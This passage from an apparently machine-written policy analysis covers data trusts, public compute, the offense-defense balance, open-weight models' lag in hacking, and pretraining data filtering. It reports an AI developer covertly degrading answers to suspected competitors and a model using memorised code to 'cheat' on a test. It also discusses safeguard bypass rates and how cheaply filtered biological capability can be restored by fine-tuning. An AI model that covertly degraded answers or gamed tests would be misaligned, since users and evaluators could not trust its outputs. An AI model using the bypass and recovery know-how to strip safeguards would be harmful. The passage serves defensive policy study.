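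A royalty is easier for newcomers to afford than a fixed price. At a hypothetical 2 percent, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $200 million a year, while a startup with $1 million would pay $20,000. The funds would also grow if AI took over more paid work, which is when people would need them most.

The proposal depends on developers being unable to get good data elsewhere. Chan and colleagues recognise that model-written text could reduce the need for human data, and this problem has grown since 2023. Established companies already hold copies of the web, and anyone can download tens of trillions of tokens from public collections. A trust formed now would have most leverage over new human feedback and over newcomers without their own archives. Unless the law also restricted the old copies, the trust could restrict startups more than the companies it was meant to restrain.

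Chan and colleagues distinguish democracy from free access. They worry that unrestricted access would prevent societies from limiting harmful uses, and they would let the trust require developers to offer a model only through a controlled server, which would rule out open weights. The trust might therefore appeal more to advocates of nonproliferation than to advocates of an open commons.

The trustees would decide who may train on the nation's data and on what terms. Chan and colleagues want the board to represent many parts of society and report regularly to the legislature, but they leave the rest of its structure for later. Appointments are a weak point, because a party that could choose most of the trustees could offer easy terms to friendly companies and demand audits from the others.

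### Public compute and a research commons

Public compute addresses the shortage of computing power, which is a tighter constraint than access to data. Switzerland trained Apertus on a national supercomputer, which let a university project match the training compute of a Meta model. According to Open Future, the German association LAION had earlier petitioned for a publicly funded, democratically controlled European facility that could build large models.

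In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four "AI gigafactories" closer to frontier scale, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At the chip speed assumed earlier, one gigafactory could supply about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 70 percent of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. If the operators divided that time equally among a hundred teams, each would get 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, little more than half of what Apertus needed.

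Public compute can therefore support either many modest projects or one large one. Sharing computing time among many users helps universities and small companies compete in specialised markets. Concentrating it might produce a public rival to the frontier developers, but an official would have to choose who built it. Random selection among qualified applicants would limit favouritism in small grants, but few governments would use a lottery to choose who builds a frontier model. The facility would still buy its chips from the same few suppliers.

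Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants a research commons that would combine most of the missing inputs. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it, and it would give leading researchers from many institutions frontier-scale compute, access to the best models and operational support. He takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and does not argue for unconditional openness. But he objects to a few private companies deciding who can work at the frontier, as they do now, and argues that safety improves when independent experts can find mistakes.

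Konwinski points to an Anthropic policy that let the company make some answers worse, without telling the customer, when the customer appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. Konwinski sees a greater problem in the company's assumption that it had the right to make that decision. The episode also shows why open data cannot replace access to models, because researchers who study a closed model depend on its developer to give them honest answers.

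Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity will lead researchers to ideas the companies overlook. This is plausible for new training methods and tests of existing models, but less so for capabilities that appear only in very large training runs.

His main precedent is the internet, whose public protocols let anyone build on it without permission. Thousands of companies did, which supports part of his case. But a protocol, unlike a chip, can serve everyone at once. Google and Meta also became dominant on the open internet, so open protocols did not keep power dispersed.

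Konwinski does not name a body that would decide who gets access to the commons. The funders of the commons could have considerable influence, and the companies that supplied models could withdraw them. A researcher whose work embarrassed one of those companies would need protection, such as long contracts and a selection panel that the donors could not dismiss.

Keeping data and compute under separate control would reduce these risks. A ministry that ran both the data trust and the national supercomputer could shut out a developer completely. If the training data were free to download and several countries or universities offered compute, a developer turned down by one provider could apply to another. Open data would then spread power more than it can on its own, because no single official could withhold everything a developer needed.

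## Whether wider access helps attackers or defenders more

Giving more developers access to AI also gives access to more criminals and to more people who protect hospitals and power grids. Which side gains more depends on the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. If a dataset mostly helps defenders, publishing it can make people safer even though some attackers will use it too. The balance looks considerably better for defenders in computer security than in biology.

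### Growing investment on both sides

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models an attack with the function E[S] = F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the attacker's expected success. Investment can mean money or capability, so a better tool counts as a larger investment. Increasing A and D in the same proportion shows whether scaling favors the attacker or the defender.

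In some conflicts, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling. For example, a wall along half of a country's border achieves little because an invader can go around it, so the second half is worth much more than the first. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

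Their model of computer security works similarly. Suppose a program has N undiscovered flaws. Attackers find A of them at random and defenders find D. Defenders fix whatever they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

E[S] = A × (1 − D/N)

The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides put in equal effort.

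| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

A public dataset that made everyone's tools twice as effective could therefore help either side. If it raised the number of flaws each side found from 10 to 20, the number the attacker could use would rise from 9 to 16. If each side went from finding 40 flaws to finding 80, the number the attacker could use would fall from 24 to 16.

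In the model, attackers and defenders find flaws independently, and programmers add no new ones. If both sides used the same AI model, they would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders. But programmers who write code faster with AI may also add flaws faster, and defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce OD-scaling:

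1. A defender who fully covers a point of attack can stop an attack there.
2. With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
3. With less investment, the attacker can probably find a weak point.
4. The attack achieves something if it gets through at any point, and fails if it gets through nowhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because a ship can't completely surround itself with interceptors. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile and the ship fires two at every missile, four out of 100 missiles get through, or 40 out of 1,000. So if both sides invest ten times as much, the ship takes ten times as many hits.

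Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Vaccines seem more like interceptors than a wall, since each protects against one pathogen or a few related ones, and an attacker can choose one it doesn't cover. Filtered air is closer to a wall because it works against many airborne pathogens. A country that relied on vaccines alone might never reach the point where further investment favours defence.

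Some people doubt that the balance will shift much. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears of a large shift to predictions that the world would collapse when oil production peaked. High oil prices gave people reason to find more oil and use less of it, just as heavy losses from attacks would give them reason to spend more on defence. This is plausible for hacking, where most attacks are survivable and companies can learn from them. The argument is much less reassuring for a pandemic that kills millions of people before anyone adjusts.

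Others point to the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from war. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that such deaths do not measure the balance. For example, two countries that could easily destroy each other may stay at peace because each fears the other.

### What publication gives each side

A public release rarely helps attackers and defenders equally. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists factors for judging whether publishing research increases or reduces misuse. The paper responded to a debate over GPT-2, a text generator whose full release OpenAI had delayed in 2019. Critics of the delay borrowed their reasoning from computer security, where researchers often publish the details of a flaw about a month after warning the software's maker.

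Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with software vulnerabilities was misleading, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, that a software update can't change. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone.

The table applies their factors to software records, which describe known flaws and their fixes, and to pathogen data, which consists of measurements that show what makes a pathogen more harmful.

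| Factor | Software vulnerability records | Data on what makes pathogens more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, by finding flaws themselves or trading them | Rarely, unless they have a good laboratory |
| Could attackers understand it? | Many could, especially with AI tools | Only people with scientific training, though AI may help others |
| How much else would attackers need? | Sometimes very little | Materials, equipment and practical skill |
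| Does the same knowledge serve attack and defence? | Yes, since a fix can reveal the flaw | Yes, since it can also guide vaccine design |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | The software's maker might not know about the flaw | Researchers elsewhere might have to repeat the work |
| How many more people would work on defence? | Potentially thousands of programmers | A smaller number of specialised laboratories |
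| Is there an effective defence? | Usually | For some pathogens but not others |
| How hard is it to spread the defence? | Easy for software that updates itself | Slow and expensive |

Pathogen data is safer to share than records of software flaws in one respect, because an attacker would still have a lot of difficult laboratory work to do. But defences against pathogens are less available and more expensive, and the data gives attackers more that they could not have obtained themselves. Records of software flaws look fairly safe to publish once a fix is available, but a record of an unfixed flaw could help attackers immediately.

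Publication helps some attackers much more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For example, a government weapons programme could measure a virus itself, and a novice would not know how to use the published measurements. A small group with scientific training and little money would benefit most.

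In the earlier example of the universities and the sect, the new corpus gave the dangerous capability only to developers with between 2 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, because those with more compute could already build the model and those with less still couldn't. The danger of releasing the corpus therefore depends heavily on who is in that range.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument for publishing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because every researcher could use it. Instead, they say, researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They apply the same rule to the argument that a publication adds little to what is already available. For datasets, this second use of the rule goes too far, because withholding another copy of a file that anyone can download doesn't protect anyone.

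They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. But they deliberately leave out benefits other than security, such as scientific progress and economic growth. A release could therefore make misuse somewhat more likely and still be worthwhile.

### Patches and vaccines

A patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw. Programmers can often write one within a few weeks, and they only have to write it once. Copying it costs almost nothing, and many computers install patches automatically. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing the code on the site's servers. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026).

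Vaccines take much longer because scientists have to test a candidate on people, factories have to make every dose, and health workers have to give injections one person at a time. Some people also refuse them. Companies chose COVID-19 vaccine candidates within weeks, but the public in Britain and the United States had to wait until December 2020 for a vaccine, and scientists still have none for HIV.

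A disease also spreads while people prepare their defences. If the number of infections doubles every week, it grows sixteenfold in four weeks and about 4,000-fold in twelve. Computer worms can spread by themselves too, but an administrator can disconnect a network far more easily than a government can keep a population at home.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, draw the same contrast. They think the makers of important software may have needed only a few weeks to prepare for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whereas vaccines and stockpiles take a long time. They consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible.

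Software defenders can still be too slow. In an experiment by Ament and colleagues, an open-weight model exploited published fixes before users had the updates. The researchers explicitly make no claim about how open-weight models affect the overall balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

Some machines are also much harder to update than a browser. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks. Old hospital and factory equipment may be similar, because somebody has to visit each machine to update it and perhaps take it out of service. Wider access to hacking tools is therefore more dangerous for hospitals and factories than for the companies that make browsers.

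### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the most detailed comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

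AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 suited people with little security experience, and the hardest eight called for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty.

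In the second, models had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The main simulation had 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had few such simulations. It also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

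Epoch AI took a different approach in October, using a cybersecurity index that combines scores from many tests, most of which involve turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, from April. It was therefore about six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

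| Estimate | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the difference between AISI's and Epoch's figures comes from how they count the months. AISI compares the release dates of two models. Epoch appears to count back from October, although Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Epoch's gap would be about four to five months if measured between release dates. AISI also ran its own tests under consistent conditions, while Epoch combined results from tests that measure somewhat different skills.

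The lag also varies by developer. NIST, the American standards agency, tested whether models could turn flaws into attacks that run any program on the target. Moonshot's Kimi K3 never succeeded in 41 attempts, while the most capable models averaged 20 successes. CAISI, the agency's AI testing centre, had judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

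AISI updated its estimate on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which says the gap has "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security.

The best closed models had advanced further by then. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run. If AI improves faster while the lag between open and closed models stays the same, defenders who can use the best closed models will have a larger advantage over attackers who use open ones. But the attackers will still reach any fixed capability the same number of months after the defenders do.

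### Open weights and open data

These studies measure how soon people can download a model with a given skill, but they do not show how much of that skill came from public data. A model that is good at hacking may have learned from public code, private exercises or another model's answers, and its developer may also have had better algorithms or more chips.

Public code helped a model in one test. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined.

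In some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, but in others it only supported what the model had already found, so that figure does not mean public data accounted for 80 percent of the model's ability. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too. The result also suggests that tests based on public code can overstate how well a model would find flaws in unfamiliar software.

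The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may have been weak at hacking partly because Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. This explanation fits the scores, but Moonshot has not published the training data that could confirm it.

Nobody has isolated how much open data contributes to the spread of hacking skill. Researchers could train two models with the same compute, leaving public security data out of one, and see how much each helped attackers and defenders. Without such experiments, a government can't use a lag of four to seven months to calculate how much sooner a data commons would let attackers catch up.

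### Giving defenders access first

In 2026, Anthropic tried to use the lag to help defenders through Project Glasswing, which gave them early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives defenders early access to its models.

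The model with 100 flaws shows why a head start could help defenders. If each side has found 50 flaws and defenders have fixed theirs, attackers can use 25. If defenders have found and fixed 90 by the time attackers find 50, attackers can use only five. The benefit depends on fixing the flaws as well as finding them, and Mosk's comparison of participating firms with others is encouraging on this point.

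Mythos Preview's head start over rival closed models was short. About a month after Anthropic announced the model, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten runs, versus three of ten for Mythos Preview. But defenders keep their advantage when the competitor is also closed, because its developer can still refuse dangerous requests and ban users.

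Open-weight models are a bigger problem for this strategy. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in September, judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and lacked meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Epoch's index put GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, which suggests it had not quite caught up.

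Many defenders got no head start. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that the White House delayed wider access to Mythos, partly because computing power was scarce. In June the administration banned access to the model worldwide, then lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Chip shortages can therefore hold back defenders as well as attackers, and a government that controls access can shut out the people it wants to protect.

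Open-weight models can help defenders whom the early-access programmes leave out. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

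In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare. Uren (2026) reads their warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people.

The worst predictions had not come true by late October. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been an open-weight model from the start. After that month's surge in disclosed flaws, he largely stood by this view, though nervously, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The lack of a catastrophe so soon after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence, because criminals also need time to learn new tools.

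In biology, defenders would find it harder to use a head start of a few months. A government could let vaccine researchers work with sensitive measurements before anyone else, perhaps under access rules like the Biosecurity Data Levels. The researchers might find a promising vaccine sooner, but they would still have to test and manufacture it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want governments to have biological defences like those Toner recommends in place before AI models make biological attacks easier.

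## Whether withholding data keeps a capability out of a model

People who argue for restricting dangerous data assume that a model can't do what it never learned from its training data. Researchers have tested this by removing a subject from a corpus, training a model on the rest, and measuring what the model can still do. Withholding data does weaken a model in that subject, and the effect usually lasts longer than safeguards added after training. But someone who has the model's weights and the missing data can often restore the ability for very little money.

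### Filtering and refusal

Developers normally let a model learn everything first, then fine-tune it to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the weights. People can sometimes reach it with a cleverly worded prompt, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can train the refusals away. Unlearning methods go further by altering a trained model to disrupt its knowledge of a subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training had consistently been enough to undo earlier safeguards of these kinds. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text.

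Data filtering happens before pretraining, so the finished model has little unwanted knowledge to suppress. The hard part is finding the documents to remove among the hundreds of millions in a modern corpus.

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, then searched the corpus for those terms. More than 90 percent of the documents in the corpus contained too few of the terms to need further checking. A classifier, a small model trained to sort text into categories, could then separate the worrying documents from ordinary biology. The whole process took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, which was about 8 percent of the pretraining documents.

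### Deep Ignorance

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens, which takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. The team then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original four-choice test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The team also used a second version of the test that didn't present the choices side by side.

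The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, but showed no clear loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. The two safeguards performed about equally well until the researchers trained the models further. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents might therefore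 remove the safeguard by accident.

Filtering did not help when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so they recommend combining the two safeguards. No combination they tried worked when a model was both trained further and given the relevant text.

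They point out that a person who can search for a document may not need a model to repeat what it says. This is fair for simple facts, and their test required little more, since they designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the abstract. The argument is less reassuring when a more capable model can explain a difficult paper to someone who would not otherwise understand it.

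Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other teams found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this difference arises because models learn a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, but need no special knowledge to be abusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

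Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether missing information explains the filtered models' durability. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they tested the same models and found that filtering's advantage could disappear or even reverse under different conditions.

### Deciding what to remove

How well a filter works depends on how accurately it identifies dangerous material. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reports that accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25. The filter therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model did not get significantly worse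 at prose, programming or general knowledge.

The classifier that had done best on artificial examples did poorly on real documents. When the team used it as a second check, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues think the artificial examples may have differed too much from actual web pages.

Strict filters, by contrast, remove too much harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that caught 98 percent of the target material. It removed over 8 percent of the developer's training data, but only 44 percent of the removed text was on the target subject.

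Removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents can discard less harmless text and catch dangerous material inside otherwise harmless pages. Models can learn from such short passages. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this method on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

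After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both gaps grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams but did not get noticeably worse at subjects far from medicine, although token filtering made them slightly worse at biology. The researchers could still teach the token-filtered model to decline medical questions, so it could recognise the subject despite knowing little about it.

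The factor of 7,000 is like a compute-equivalent gain in reverse. A developer who tried to compensate by training longer on the same filtered text would need an impossible amount of compute, but one who has some medical text would not. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a model with about a billion parameters that had been trained on a corpus without medical documents. After training on roughly 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

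Glarou and Jaggi then made the model worse at medicine at regular intervals during pretraining. This did little harm to other subjects and raised the requirement to about 2.1 million tokens, or some twenty novels, which is still not much text to collect. The improvement over filtering alone was about threefold for their smallest model and twentyfold for their largest, so the method may be more useful at larger scales.

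These amounts are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, probably in part because the tests differ. A model can learn to predict the vocabulary and style of medical papers before it can answer hard questions about their contents, so how durable a filter appears depends heavily on how researchers define recovery.

### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Filtering training data is the usual safeguard for open biological models. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA from every domain of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and published the weights, code and the rest of the data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the omission made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. ESM3-open, which designs proteins, was trained on 2.78 billion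 natural proteins. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says the company removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, gave Evo 2 some of the kind of data its developers had excluded. On a test of predictions about a virus the model had never seen, its score rose from 0.5, which is chance level, to 0.59. A specialised tool built for that task scored 0.8, so someone who wanted only that prediction would have done better to use it. The experiment showed that some of the lost ability returned, but not how much, because nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

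In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved that problem by training both kinds of model themselves. They used the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained every model on the same amount of data. They compared an unfiltered corpus with four filtered ones, which the table lists from most to least strict.

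| Filter | What the researchers removed | Proteins removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2.4 million | 4.8% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 435,000 | 0.9% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 131,000 | 0.3% |
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect people | 56,000 | 0.1% |

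One of their tests used laboratory experiments, called assays, that had measured the effects of many different mutations on a protein. Each model ranked the mutations, and the researchers compared its ranking with the laboratory's using rank correlation, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

At 3 billion parameters, the tier 1 filter lowered the average correlation on 31 viral assays by 0.124 and hardly changed results on 186 assays of other proteins. The drop was 0.068 at 650 million parameters and was not significant in smaller models. The effect grew with model size because the filtered models improved less on viral proteins as they got larger. From the smallest model to the largest, the viral score rose by 0.196 without the filter but only 0.071 with it, while the score on other proteins rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

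The decline varied widely between virus families. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation fell by 0.342 across six assays. This was the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any decline. Across nine assays of viruses from the influenza family, the correlation fell by only 0.018. A filter that looks moderately effective on average can therefore have almost no effect for a particular virus.

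Broader filtering also had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the tier 0 filter removed 42 times as many proteins as tier 3 but impaired the model's predictions of viral sequences only about 1.6 times as much. This favours narrow restrictions, though the advantage of broader filters grew in larger models.

### The price of recovery

Maiwald and colleagues then gave the filtered models the missing viral proteins, and almost all of the lost performance came back. No recovery they measured took more than 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the upper bound for the largest model. That much compute takes about 20 hours on one H100 chip and costs just under $80. Pretraining the same model took more than 200 times as much.

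The compute needed for recovery did rise with model size, and the researchers suggest that it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Their own figures make this doubtful for any well-funded group. Between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, a twentyfold increase, the compute rose between 30- and 80-fold. If it kept rising at that rate, recovery in a model with 60 billion parameters would cost a few thousand dollars. That is a crude extrapolation from a few measurements, but it would have to be too low by a very large factor for chips to become the main difficulty.

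The recovery used about 4,000 times less compute than even the low threshold for biological models in President Biden's order. So once the weights are public, compute is hardly a barrier at this step, and filtering the training data protects an open model only to the extent that the missing data is hard to get.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that if the weights and the data are both public, filtering slows or deters people but doesn't stop them. Lack of skill is another obstacle, but GovAI warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from biological models, so it is likely to shrink.

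The same reasoning seems to hold for language models, where the gap between the cost of data and the cost of computing is even larger. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long training runs used to test the Deep Ignorance models would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text could cost tens of thousands of dollars, because the data and tests they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make. That total probably overstates an attacker's expenses, since it includes writing and checking the test questions. But even at $10,000, the text would cost 200 times as much as the computing.

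Text on subjects that are well covered in public is free. Rathi and Radford, and separately Glarou and Jaggi, took the medical papers for their recovery tests from the Common Pile, an openly licensed corpus. Medicine is harmless and nobody would want to remove it from a commons, but the example shows how one group's open corpus can supply what another group's filter left out. A developer who removes a subject from an open model's training data gains little if anyone can download a well-organised collection on that subject.

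Filtering can even create a collection of dangerous documents, because a developer has to gather them in one place to remove them. The removed documents may be more useful to an attacker than the corpus they came from. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents they removed, and Maiwald and colleagues did not release their withheld data, models or fine-tuning code. The curators of a commons would need to be just as careful, and publishing a list of excluded files would partly defeat the purpose of excluding them.

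Cheap recovery also helps legitimate users. If restoring the ability costs $80, a vaccine laboratory with lawful access to the data can download the filtered model and train it on that data. Controls on the data, such as the Biosecurity Data Levels, are then the main barrier to everyone else. These controls work only for data that is not already public. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding sequences out of their estimate because most of the relevant ones are in public databases.

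A developer who keeps the weights private is in a stronger position because the filter is only one of several safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a developer could train a model without the sensitive material and let only trusted users connect the model to a database of that material.

### Learning from permitted data

Controlling the withheld data would achieve much less if a model could infer the same things from the remaining data. Maiwald and colleagues' results are fairly encouraging on this point. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, performance fell mostly on those families, so the models did not simply make up for the missing data with what they had learned from other viruses.

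But the researchers also trained a filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter permitted. This closed 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model on one group of viral assays and 33 percent on another. The unfiltered model improved with the same training and stayed ahead. A government that controlled only viral measurements would therefore have to expect permitted data to restore some of a filtered model's ability on viral proteins.

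A filtered model may also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in the hidden layers of biological models whose developers tried to exclude it. Black and colleagues mention a related worry, that very capable models might infer a missing subject from related material.

Filtering could become more or less effective as models grow. In the experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues, larger models lost more from filtering, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. But even the Deep Ignorance models were trained with about 1/20,000 of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Those models answered short questions, and the protein models predicted sequences and ranked mutations. None of these experiments tested a model that could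 reason for hours, run programs and check its own conclusions. Such a model might derive some of what its developer had withheld, though probably less in biology than in programming.

### Test scores and real harm

All of these studies use proxies for the ability to hurt people, with medical exams standing in for weapons knowledge and rankings of mutations for pathogen design. Maiwald and colleagues say that they measured capability, not risk, and that no benchmark yet connects the two for models like theirs.

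The error could go either way. A large fall in the score may mean little if an attacker's main difficulty is laboratory work, because a model that knows fewer facts could be almost as useful to them. Black and colleagues also point out that an attacker can tolerate many more failures than a vaccine developer can. A model that is usually wrong but occasionally produces something dangerous might score badly and still be a threat. A recovered score is also ambiguous. A model that again predicts viral sequences as well as an unfiltered one may not help with any dangerous task, particularly if the unfiltered one was weak to begin with. ESM-2 models are relatively poor at predictions about viruses even when no data has been removed.

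A more direct test would give some novices a filtered model and others an unfiltered one, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Repeating the comparison after restoring the missing data would show whether the $80 recovery makes the filtered model more useful to novices or only raises its score.

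## Which kinds of data matter most

Laboratory measurements of a virus are hard to get and ordinary web pages aren't, so a rule that suits one dataset can be pointless or harmful for another. Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the dataset raise a specific dangerous capability? A collection of old newspapers and a table of mutations that help a virus spread differ mainly in this respect.
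2. Is it still scarce, or already public? Scarce data is the most useful to publish and the only kind worth guarding.
3. Do frontier developers already have an equivalent? If they don't, publication helps the leaders as well as newcomers.
4. Do defenders need it? A restriction that keeps out attackers may also slow the people who write patches and design vaccines.
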